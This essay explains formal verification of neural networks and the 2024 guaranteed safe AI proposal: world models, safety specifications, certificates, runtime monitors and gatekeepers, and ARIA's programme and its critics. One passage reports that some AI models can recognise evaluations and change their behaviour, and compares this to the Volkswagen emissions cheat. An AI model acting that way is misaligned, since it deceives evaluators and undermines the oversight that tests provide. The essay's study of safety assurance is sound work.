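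Researchers have begun trying to verify language models directly. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also develop the verifier NeuralSAT, describe their 2026 paper *ZonoGPT* in its title as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models. But GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers and over a thousand times as many as VGGNet16. A language model also runs once for every word or part of a word it writes, and each run depends on the text so far, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds of runs in sequence. Even with a fast enough verifier, someone would still have to define the property to be proved.

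### Wrong answers from verifiers

Some verifiers make mistakes. Reluplex reported counterexamples for two ACAS Xu networks that have none, because it rounded numbers during the calculation. Wang and colleagues explain that if a unit's output is between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002 and the computer rounds it to zero, multiplying it by a weight of 1,000 gives zero instead of at least 0.00001. ReluVal avoids this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so its ranges may be slightly too wide but never too narrow.

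Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT in the main track of the 2026 competition, 58 from another established tool, nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. These totals combine false proofs with faulty or missing counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous because they look just like correct ones, while anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

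Finding false proofs requires cases with known answers, so the α,β-CROWN team built networks with counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. On these 60 cases, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Most benchmarks have no such check. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so it is unclear from the results whether ACT was better or just made more undetected errors. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

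Rounding also makes it unclear which network a proof covers. Verifiers usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds, and two computers may round differently. Until 2025 the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so one tool could earn points for proving a property while another earned points for refuting it. To prevent this, the 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly and its output to be checked on one reference program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another system.

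The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program can check. People would then need to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

### Training a network to be provable

Wing asked whether engineers could make a model "correct by construction" by including P as a constraint during training. For robustness, the usual approach is to run interval analysis inside the training program. For each training image, the program calculates ranges for the network's outputs over all the allowed changes and derives from them an upper bound on the loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a mixture such as

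(1 − λ) × (loss on the worst altered image an attack can find) + λ × (upper bound on the loss over all altered images)

where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the provable bound gets.

The two-pixel classifier described earlier, which answers "stop sign" if 3x₁ − 2x₂ is positive, shows why this can make a model less accurate. Its answer for the picture (0.5, 0.6) is not safe against changes of 0.1 per pixel. If training changes the formula to 3x₁ − x₂, those changes can lower the result only to 0.5, so the answer is safe. But the new classifier also labels the picture (0.3, 0.8) a stop sign, which the old one did not. If that picture isn't a stop sign, training has introduced an error while making the first answer safe.

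Kaulen trained image classifiers in this way with some of the best current methods. "Correct and proved" in this table means that the network labels the test image correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the label:

| Test images | Allowed change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
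| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training for provable robustness to brightness changes of less than 1 per cent lowers that figure by about 12 percentage points, and still yields no proof for a third of the images. Networks trained for changes of about 3 per cent mislabel more than four in ten unaltered images. Such a loss of accuracy would be very serious in a car, especially as the guarantee doesn't cover graffiti.

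Some proofs are missing because the verifier ran out of time. Kaulen also trained a wider network for the smallest CIFAR-10 changes. It was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but α,β-CROWN proved only 60.3 per cent of its answers and reached the 1,000-second limit on another 14.3 per cent. The wider network may be more robust, but nobody can tell until a faster verifier finishes those cases.

Training with a constraint makes a proof more likely, but a separate verifier still has to check each image. The percentages describe 10,000 test images per network. To claim that two thirds of future photographs will be equally safe, an engineer has to assume that those photographs resemble the test images, which is an assumption about D.

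### From a component to the whole system

Even a complete proof about a vision network would not prove that the car using it is safe. Wing asks how a property of one component "lifts" to the system, and how to divide an AI system into parts that people can verify separately. For ordinary software, engineers write a contract for each part, stating its assumptions and guarantees. If every part's assumptions follow from the other parts' guarantees, engineers can combine the separate proofs.

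Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. A neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, and a controller brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 30 metres. If the estimate is never more than 2 metres too long, the car starts braking at least 28 metres from the obstacle and, ignoring delays, stops at least 3 metres short of it. Proving the controller's part takes only school physics, but the network's part requires a proof that its estimate is accurate enough for every picture the camera might take.

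Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry used a similar braking system in 2022 to explain why AI is hard to verify. They named five challenges: modelling the environment, specifying what the system should do, modelling systems that learn, building fast enough provers, and designing systems that are correct from the start. Specification is probably hardest for perception. Specifying that a network detects pedestrians correctly would require a formal definition of a pedestrian, which they consider extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to write. They add that a program written by hand would face the same problem, because nobody could say exactly what it was supposed to do.

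They therefore recommend specifying the whole system first. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easier to state than "the network recognises pedestrians", and engineers can work out from it what the network has to achieve. In the example above, the car avoids a collision as long as the estimate is less than 5 metres too long. Seshia and his co-authors also suggest describing inputs by features of the scene, such as where the other cars are and what time of day it is, with a renderer that turns each scene into a picture. If s is a scene, d(s) the true distance in it and R the renderer, the requirement becomes

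M(R(s)) < d(s) + 5 for every scene s in the class S

This formula does not define a pedestrian, because whoever builds the renderer has already decided what pedestrians look like. A verifier can check the formula, but the result depends on whether R produces realistic pictures and whether S includes the scenes the car will encounter.

Two of the competition's benchmarks have this form. In one, a network generates the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved in 8 of 21 cases that the two distances agree closely enough, and found counterexamples in 12. In the other, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. Several tools proved in 59 of 60 cases that the steering network's output stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula. An engineer can then use the formula in place of the network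 when analysing the aircraft's path, which is the kind of lifting Wing asked about. In both benchmarks a trained network generates the pictures, and these proofs don't establish that the pictures match what a real camera would see.

Moving systems are also harder to verify because each decision affects the next input. To verify a vehicle's controller over time, a tool has to calculate every position the vehicle could be in after one step, then every position that could follow from those, and so on. If each step makes the calculated range 5 per cent too wide, the range is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps, and the tool can no longer rule out a crash. A simulation doesn't accumulate this error because it follows one path at a time.

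Wing cites a case study in which researchers used a tool called Verisig on a small-scale racing car with a neural network controller. They compared networks that differed in design and in the amount of input data, and Wing writes that they identified a gap between simulation and verification. A simulator can run designs that a verifier can't yet handle, but safe runs in simulation don't prove that the car will never crash.

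Engineers can prove some properties without following the system through time. The 2026 competition included a controller for a simplified model of a small drone and a function V that measures how far the drone is from its resting state. If V decreases at every step from every state in a region, the drone must come to rest, so a verifier needs to check only one step. The verifier α,β-CROWN resolved all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. The benchmark uses another small network to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

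Where proof is impractical, VerifAI searches for failures. The user describes a family of scenes, and the tool runs simulations to look for ones in which the car breaks a stated requirement. It can treat this as an optimisation problem, for instance by favouring scenes in which the car comes closest to hitting something. Seshia and his co-authors report that people have applied it to industrial-scale systems in driving and aerospace.

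Another option is to leave the network unverified and check its decisions while it runs. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, added "shields" to simulated cars to prevent collisions with other road users. A shield is a separate component that uses a model of the car and its surroundings to compute which actions are safe, and overrides the driving agent when the agent chooses an unsafe one. This avoids the problem of size, because the shield doesn't have to analyze the agent's millions of weights. But someone has to model how pedestrians move, and the shield may intervene too late if a real pedestrian steps into the road faster than the model allows.

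## 2024: the proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The shield on a simulated car needs a model of how pedestrians move, a definition of a collision, and a procedure that checks each action against both. In May 2024, a group of 17 researchers called for the same three components on a far larger scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They called the approach guaranteed safe AI and intended it for AI systems that are highly autonomous and generally intelligent, or that work where mistakes are dangerous.

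The first two authors are David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse. The other 15 are Alessandro Abate, Nora Ammann, Clark Barrett, Yoshua Bengio, Ben Goldhaber, Joe Halpern, Steve Omohundro, Stuart Russell, Sanjit Seshia, Christian Szegedy, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Max Tegmark, Joshua Tenenbaum, Jeannette Wing and Ding Zhao. All 17 make the paper's claims jointly. Several had already worked on verification, including Seshia, who had analysed the braking system described above, and Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

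A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, which other people can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

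This definition covers a family of approaches, since there are many ways to build each component. Dalrymple and colleagues thought researchers could plausibly carry out the strategy fairly soon with enough effort.

### The case against relying on tests

Developers mostly judge the safety of an advanced AI system by testing it. They give it tasks, ask experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and release it if nothing too serious turns up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this inadequate for systems that could do great harm, because failing to find harmful behaviour doesn't show that there is none.

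Even under ideal conditions, detecting rare failures can take millions of tests. Suppose a system causes a disaster at random, on average once in a million uses. It has a 37 per cent chance of passing a million tests without a failure, and testers would need three million to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If the system then changes, they have to start again. They also can't run some tests at all, such as letting a system release a dangerous virus to find out whether it would.

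This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. A highly capable system might not. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them, so more tests of the same kind would have produced more misleadingly good results. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training, without anyone deliberately programming it to. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which summarises a report chaired by Bengio, some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

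A proof that covers every input avoids the problem, because it holds whether or not an input reveals that the system is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to meet a standard closer to the one for aircraft or nuclear power stations, whose builders must show in advance that the risk of a disaster is below a stated level. Tests would still help find failures and check whether the world model is accurate.

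### What a world model has to predict

A world model has to predict what would happen if the AI system took a certain action. Suppose an AI system runs the pumps that empty a factory's tank of toxic waste water while rain keeps flowing in. The water starts 20 centimetres below the rim, and the job ends when the tank is empty. In a very simple world model, the system's pump settings might make the level rise by one centimetre in a given minute with probability 1/3 and fall by one centimetre with probability 2/3, whatever happened before.

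Such a model can leave out most of the world, including the factory's accounts and the birds on its roof, as long as what it leaves out doesn't affect the water level. But it must describe causes, not just patterns. In the factory's records, a flood alarm probably goes with high water, so a model that had learned only this pattern might predict that switching off the alarm lowers the risk of a flood. A causal model would show that high water sets off the alarm, not the other way round.

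Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if people could make them work. From weakest to strongest, the scale runs roughly as follows:

| World model | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|
| None stated | assumptions hidden in the training data and the system's design |
| A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | its accuracy in situations unlike its training data |
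| A trained system that generates causal models | tests of whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written |
| Causal models that experts have fully audited | the experts' judgement |
| Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | the laws and the facts about the starting situation |
| No particular model, because the proof covers all possible worlds | only the proof |

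A sound simplification allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, as SLAM's simplified drivers did. For the tank, an engineer could use the law that the amount of water changes only by what flows in and out. If the pumps remove at least 500 litres a minute and the inlet pipe can carry at most 400, the level must fall, regardless of how the water moves inside the tank. This proof would need no probabilities, but it would not hold if a pump broke down.

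The last option works only for properties that don't depend on the world. Someone could use it to prove that the AI system never sends a pump a speed above its limit, which would be true in any weather, but not that the tank never overflows, because that depends on the weather.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that cites the 2024 proposal, includes "guaranteed safety by design." It mentions the same range of world models, from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, and describes them as still hard to build. A world model for the tank is easy to build because engineers already understand water. For an AI system that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice.

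### What counts as harm

For the tank, the safety specification could be that the water reaches the rim with a probability of at most one in a million. It should also state whether that limit applies to each job or to a period of time. If a thousand factories each do the job once a week, they do 52,000 jobs a year, so a limit of one in a million per job permits about one overflow in 20 years among them. A limit of one in a million per minute would permit far more.

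The weakest option is again to have no specification. A collection of examples that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable is somewhat better, as is a model trained to predict such judgements. The model can be applied to cases nobody has judged, but it's a neural network itself, and a proof that uses it inherits its mistakes. Stronger options use formal rules that people can read, either written by people or proposed by a machine for people to audit. The strongest option is a specification that captures everything people want in every situation.

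Nobody knows how to write that last one, but a guarantee against serious harm needs much less. The tank's specification excludes one event that would be bad for the people who live near the factory under almost any definition of a good life, so it doesn't have to provide a definition.

Specifiers can also forbid more than they need to. If they aren't sure exactly where the rim is, because the tank has settled unevenly, they might require the water to stay at least five centimetres below it. This makes the specification easier to get right but harder to satisfy. For the simple world model above, the probability of overflow is at most about 0.95 in a million, which is just within the limit, but the bound for coming within five centimetres of the rim is about 1 in 33,000.

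People can agree on the wording of a specification and still disagree about what it means. Suppose the rule is "no spills" and the factory has a valve that drains water into a ditch. Opening the valve prevents a spill if "spill" means water going over the rim, but counts as one if the word covers any release of waste water. The 2024 definition allows for a single specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them, so the system can keep both readings. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) similarly suggests maintaining probabilities for different interpretations of a specification so that the AI system does not commit to a wrong one.

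The drawback is that the system has to be cautious. If the second reading is even 5 per cent likely to be right, opening the valve carries a 5 per cent risk of a violation, which is 50,000 times the permitted level. The system would have to ask someone what the rule means. People would probably want it to ask, as long as they answer before the tank is full.

### What the verifier produces

The verifier has to connect the other two components to the AI system and produce a certificate, a proof that someone else can check without repeating the work of finding it. The table of five states for the repaired bank program is a small example, because a reader can check it row by row without knowing how anyone came up with it.

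Certificates for probabilities can be just as short. For the tank, let d be the distance in centimetres from the water to the rim, and define

V(d) = 2⁻ᵈ

V is 1 when the water reaches the rim and halves with every centimetre below it. In the next minute d falls by one with probability 1/3 and grows by one with probability 2/3, so the average value of V after that minute is

1/3 × 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ + 2/3 × 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵈ × (2/3 + 1/3) = 2⁻ᵈ

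The average is the same as before. If the job starts with d = 20, then V starts at 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.95 in a million, and its average stays there until the job ends. V is never negative, and it is 1 whenever the tank has overflowed, so its average is at least the probability of an overflow. That probability is therefore at most 2⁻²⁰, however long the job takes.

The certificate consists of the formula for V and one line of algebra, which anyone can check in a minute. Simulating the tank would take millions of runs to reach the same conclusion with less certainty. Finding a suitable V is usually much harder than checking it, and for a realistic system V might be a neural network, like the function in the drone benchmark.

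The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system satisfies the specification in every case the world model allows. If the verifier can't produce one, it may be able to prove a bound on the probability of failure, as here. Methods that estimate this probability by sampling are weaker still. Some have a known margin of error after a given number of samples, while others eventually reach the right answer but have an unknown error when they stop. Ordinary tests rank below these, and the lowest level has no quantitative guarantee.

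Sampling introduces a different kind of probability, the chance that the verifier is wrong. Suppose the verifier certifies that the risk of an overflow is below one in a million whenever three million simulations of the tank produce none. It would wrongly approve a system just above that limit about one time in 20. To reduce that to one time in a million, it would have to require about 14 million simulations without an overflow. Running that many tests may be feasible on a computer but not with real tanks, which is one reason to want a world model even if the verifier only runs tests inside it.

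The phrase "with the system's pump settings" in the tank example also assumes that someone already knows what the AI system, a neural network, would do at every water level. The verifiers described above could establish this for a small controller but not for a large language model, so the approach may need a system whose relevant behaviour is easier to analyse.

One way around this is to verify code the network produces instead of the network itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes methods for distilling parts of what a model has learned into formally verified code. A network might learn to run the pumps, then write its method as an ordinary program that runs them instead. According to the document, this reduces what the system can do, because not everything it has learned can be written as code. The document's example is a physicist who could program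 a method of steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their mother. Running the pumps is more like steering the rocket, but driving through a crowded street may be more like recognising a person.

AI systems could also help with the other components by drafting world models and specifications and searching for proofs. A separate program could check that a proof's conclusion follows from a world model, but not that the model is accurate. To check a model's description of the rain, for example, someone has to observe the rain.

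### Two models of the same world

The guarantee for the tank is very sensitive to its world model. If the level rises with probability 2/5 a minute instead of 1/3, the right formula is V(d) = (2/3)ᵈ and the bound rises to about 1 in 3,300, some 300 times the previous figure. Engineers could easily disagree about which probability is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow the guarantee to rest on a single world model, a set of models, or a probability distribution over models. Suppose a specification permits a harm probability of at most one in a million, and there are two candidate models:

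| World model | Weight | Proved bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 in 10 million |
| B | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |

Someone who trusts the weights can average the bounds:

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001099

That is about 1.1 in a million, so the system narrowly fails. More than 90 per cent of the total comes from model B, although B is almost certainly wrong. Making the system ten times as safe under model A would hardly change the result.

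Someone who doesn't trust the weights can require the bound to hold in both models. The system then fails by a factor of 100, because the worst case is 1 in 10,000. Further evidence against B doesn't change this result unless it justifies removing B from the list.

The weighted test is easier to pass but depends heavily on B's weight, which people may have little basis for choosing. If that weight were 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the system would pass, so a company that wants to release its system has an obvious reason to prefer 0.9. The system would also pass if engineers made a single observation twice as likely under A as under B, which would lower the average to about 0.6 in a million.

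The average also doesn't show how the harm would be spread. Suppose people use the system 52,000 times a year. At the average rate of 1.1 in a million, a harmful event would be expected about every 17 years. But if A is true, the rate is at most one in about 190 years, and if B is true, it could be five a year. The real rate may not equal the average in either case. A low enough average therefore doesn't settle whether a 1 per cent chance of five harmful events a year is acceptable, and a specification could limit both.

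*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which appeared three months after the 2024 proposal, offers something between the two tests. It addresses how to estimate the risk of an action when the true hypothesis about the world is unknown. Its main results involve a search for hypotheses that are both cautious and plausible. One version of the search finds the hypothesis with the highest product of plausibility and probability of harm, then uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as the estimate.

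If the proved bounds are used as the probabilities of harm, the product is about 0.1 in a million for A and 1 in a million for B. The search picks B, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the system must not act. As evidence against B accumulates, B's product shrinks, and once B's weight is below about 1 in 1,000, the search picks A and the action goes ahead. This test is stricter than the weighted test, which lets the system act as soon as B's weight is about 0.9 per cent, but more lenient than the worst-case test, under which even a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could block every action.

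None of these tests covers a third model that nobody thought of. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* bounds the harm predicted by the true hypothesis, so its bounds also require the true hypothesis, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. Critics of guaranteed safe AI have emphasized this difficulty.

### Applications and broken assumptions

The three components vary greatly in difficulty between applications. Software is probably the easiest application. If an AI system translates an old program into a safer programming language, the world model is little more than the definitions of the two languages, since almost nothing in the outside world matters except the hardware that runs the program. The specification can require the new program to give the same results as the old one without its memory errors, and existing theorem provers can check the proof.

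For a self-driving car, engineers can write down the laws of motion and the required distance from other vehicles, but they have to make assumptions about what other drivers and pedestrians will do. Biology is even harder. Suppose an AI system designs DNA sequences and a company synthesises them. If the specification were that no sequence helps to make a disease more dangerous, the world model would have to predict what any given sequence does inside a human body, which biologists can do only in part. A more modest specification, that no sequence closely resembles one on a list of known dangers, needs no model of the body but leaves out dangers that aren't on the list.

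Any of these assumptions may be false, so a guaranteed safe system can't depend on the original proof alone for its safety. Engineers would also monitor the system while it runs, compare what happens with the world model's predictions, and hand control to a simpler backup when the two disagree. At the factory, the backup might be an operator who shuts the inlet and stops production.

This works well for large errors. Under the first world model for the tank, the level should rise in about 33 of the first 100 minutes. If it rises in 50, something is wrong, since this would happen less than one time in a thousand by chance. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the true probability of a rise is 2/5, the level will rise in about 40 of the 100 minutes, and a count at least that high occurs about one time in ten even when the model is correct. Yet this small difference raises the bound on the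 risk by a factor of about 300. A monitor sensitive enough to detect it would also interrupt many jobs that were going well.

A backup also needs enough time and a safe state to return to. A factory can stop production and a car can usually pull over, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an AI system can't take back a dangerous DNA sequence it has published. If people can't undo an action, the check has to come before it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each candidate action in its context just before the system would take it, and rejects the action if the risk is too high. Checking an action in one situation should be easier than proving in advance that the system is safe in every situation, but the guardrail has to be fast and right about each action.

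### Comparison with Wing's 2021 scheme

The 2024 proposal has nearly the same structure as the formulas in "Trustworthy AI". With W for the world model, it could be written as

W, M ⊨ P

| 2021 scheme | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| M, the system or machine-learned model | the AI system |
| E, assumptions about the environment | part of the world model |
| D, assumptions about the data | part of the world model |
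| P, the property | the safety specification |
| ⊨, the relation to be proved | what the verifier establishes |

E and D are both assumptions about what lies outside M. D only has to describe what reaches the model, such as the applications that a recruiting tool will receive. A world model must also describe what happens after the tool rejects someone, because harm is a consequence of what the system does. It has to include how the system's actions affect its later inputs, too. A car that brakes changes what its camera sees next, and a recruiting tool that keeps rejecting inexperienced people may discourage others from applying.

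Wing's earlier scheme already contained some of this. In the first version of her article, she included a model of the environment that "closes the control loop", and her self-driving car example treated safety as a possible property of the whole car. She also wanted a recruiting tool to be fair for every distribution in a class, which becomes the worst-case test above if world models replace the distributions. The title slide of her October 2024 keynote lists the 2024 paper beside her own article, but the later slides use only E, D, M and P.

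One change in the 2024 proposal is that P concerns effects on the world. Safety was one of the thirteen properties on Wing's list, but most of her examples of P, such as robustness and fairness, concern a model's outputs. The change makes P more relevant to what people fear from AI, but much harder to check. A verifier can establish that a vision network gives two pictures the same label by examining the network. Establishing that nobody gets hurt also requires information about the physical surroundings, such as where the road is.

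The intended systems also differ. Wing observed in 2020 that people developed AI systems for particular tasks, such as recognising faces or playing Go, and she wanted verifiers to make use of the task, as in her example of the dented car door. The 2024 proposal is also meant for systems with general intelligence, which have no single task for verifiers to use. The world model would have to include whatever these systems might affect, which could be almost anything unless people restrict what the systems are allowed to do.

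Finally, a guaranteed safe system must come with a quantitative guarantee. Wing's scheme could include a number, such as a bound of 0.05 on the gap between two approval rates, but it could equally well produce a plain yes or no. The guarantee is quantitative so that a regulator could set a limit on the risk and compare systems against it. For the tank, a risk of 0.95 in a million would pass and 1.1 in a million would not, even though the uncertainty about the rain is far larger than the difference between them.

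The 2024 proposal's narrower focus also leaves out fairness and transparency unless someone writes them into the specification as harms. A recruiting tool that never injures anyone could satisfy a safety specification while approving one group 12 percentage points more often than another and making decisions nobody can explain. Anyone who adds fairness to the specification has to choose between definitions of it, as ProPublica and Northpointe did.

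## 2024 to 2026: objections to the proposal and attempts to build it

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can define harm precisely enough for a proof, model the world accurately enough, verify networks as large as today's, or do all this before unverified systems are in use everywhere. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) could not settle these doubts because it described a family of approaches rather than a finished system.

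The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has been trying to build such a system since mid-2024. The web page for its programme, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the first director, and Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, later succeeded him. ARIA (2025) described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system designed to identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. An agent would propose actions, and the gatekeeper would allow only those that provably met the safety specification.

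### Defining harm

A proof that a system does no harm requires a definition of harm, and nobody has one for many of the things people fear from AI, such as manipulation. Ammann answered the proposal's critics in an essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and a commenter asked her how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology.

The obvious attempts to define acceptable influence fail. A rule that a chatbot must never cause a false belief would forbid a chemistry teacher's simplified picture of the atom, but would let the chatbot talk a lonely user out of their savings using only true statements. A rule against changing what users want would forbid a lot of good advice. Influence may be acceptable if the user would approve of it after thinking it over with all the facts, as a philosopher might propose, but no program can compute what a person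 would conclude.

Defenders reply that engineers can start in narrow domains and specify only part of what counts as harm. Ammann's examples are requirements that two parts of a system never operate at the same time and that another part have at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C.

In her programme thesis for ARIA, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI system did nothing. Suppose a hospital has a 2 per cent chance of running out of an antibiotic in any month. The specification could allow an AI system that places the orders to raise this to at most 2.1 per cent. The system would then not violate the specification merely because a factory fire might cause a shortage anyway.

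"Doing nothing" still needs a definition, though. It could mean that the hospital's staff keep ordering as before, or that nobody orders anything. If nobody orders, the hospital will almost certainly run out, so nearly any plan passes, including one much worse than the staff's.

Someone has to choose between such readings, and part of ARIA's work addresses that choice. Ammann wants ways for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining methods to combine their preferences when they disagree.

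Experience since 2024 suggests that narrow specifications are feasible but take a lot of work. One team in ARIA's programme studied the supply of medicines, where people already count the main quantities, such as stocks and deliveries. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library and mathematical models of its processes to find the most promising applications. Security is easier to specify. Some of ARIA's newer projects aim to contain AI agents, and one possible rule is that programs inside a container may write only to certain files. This would block many ways of causing harm, even though the rule doesn't mention harm.

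The reply does not cover the commenter's example. Ammann's list of possible applications includes operating systems, power grids and clinical trials, but none concerns how a chatbot affects the person talking to it.

### Modelling bodies, societies and attackers

Even if people agree on a specification, the proof is about a world model, and Andrew Dickson argued in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no such model will be good enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his main example, the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software had no internal design errors. They proved nothing about the physical process of landing, or even about what would happen if a transistor failed, so the software could have run correctly while a torn parachute caused a crash.

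Dickson also argued that a prediction needs data about the starting situation as well as correct laws. To predict what a new virus would do to a patient, a model would need to include facts about that patient's body.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software testing tool with about a million users, made a similar argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

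Hatfield-Dodds criticised *Provably safe systems* (2023) by Tegmark and Omohundro, who both also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. *Provably safe systems* claimed that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely and define "guardrails" that limit what actions can occur. Hatfield-Dodds objected to its idea that a machine for making DNA should require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and said that about 40 per cent of human RNA is still unknown.

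A weaker safety requirement would avoid most of the biology, including the need to simulate a human body. A board of experts could keep a list of approved sequences, and engineers could prove that the machine's software rejects everything else. The proof would then be about comparing two strings of letters. The experts could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, and researchers would have to wait for permission to try anything new.

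Ammann's own reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. She wants models that give probabilities where people know them and only limits elsewhere. If the limits are wide enough, the model is what she calls a "sound overapproximation", like SLAM's simplified drivers, and a proof about it also holds for the world. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting situation, as long as the limits allow for what nobody has measured.

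This also answers part of an older objection. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. A revision matters only if it pushes something outside the limits. Relativity changed the predicted motion of a car at 20 metres per second by a few parts in 10¹⁵, so it would not have invalidated any sensible proof about braking. But Goertzel was talking about artificial general intelligence, for which it is much harder to know what limits would be wide enough.

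Wide limits can also make a guarantee useless. Suppose a pedestrian is standing two metres from a car's lane, and the car must be able to stop before the pedestrian gets there. The car can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. If the model allows pedestrians to move at up to 10 metres per second, about as fast as a sprinter, the pedestrian could reach the lane in 0.2 seconds, so the car must pass at no more than 1.6 metres per second, or walking pace. If the model limits pedestrians to 2 metres per second, the car can travel at 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres an hour, but the proof no longer covers a child who runs into the road.

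A commenter on Ammann's essay thought this problem was fatal, and called it "risible" to claim that sound models with useful limits are feasible. Ammann's best example doesn't refute this. Google DeepMind trained a table tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to learn to win matches against people. But the stakes were low, since misjudging a ball only loses a point, and Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no proven limit on its error.

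The same commenter liked the proposal's plan to monitor systems while they run, but thought it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is a misunderstanding, because the guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment, and a monitor can check whether they still hold. Monitoring works less well against attackers because, unlike the weather, they look for what a model of the environment leaves out and can choose when to exploit it.

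Dickson and his opponents also disagree about how strong a guarantee the proposal offers. Dickson thought its advocates were offering a failure rate of zero, and said that rough estimates would be a more reasonable goal. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the 2024 paper allows a specification to include a probability of harm and calls for a quantified bound. Martínez Suñé is right about that paper, but Dickson's reading better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who called their approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

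A bound is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, so it doesn't remove Dickson's worry. Ammann accepts that guarantees are about models, but argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions that could be wrong, and that this approach at least makes people write them down.

ARIA has not produced much evidence on this question so far. It funded 22 theory projects, which, according to ARIA, are meant to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs that can represent different kinds of uncertainty. These languages would let people write better models, but researchers would still have to find out how pedestrians or patients behave. ARIA also funded nine teams to work on applications, two of them led from Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). It then cancelled the second round, in which it had planned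 to deploy such systems in the physical world.

### A bound on harm when the model is uncertain

If people can't agree on one world model, an AI system could start with many and use its observations to choose among them. Misleading observations could make the true model look implausible just as it predicts harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and his co-authors proved a limit on the damage this can do.

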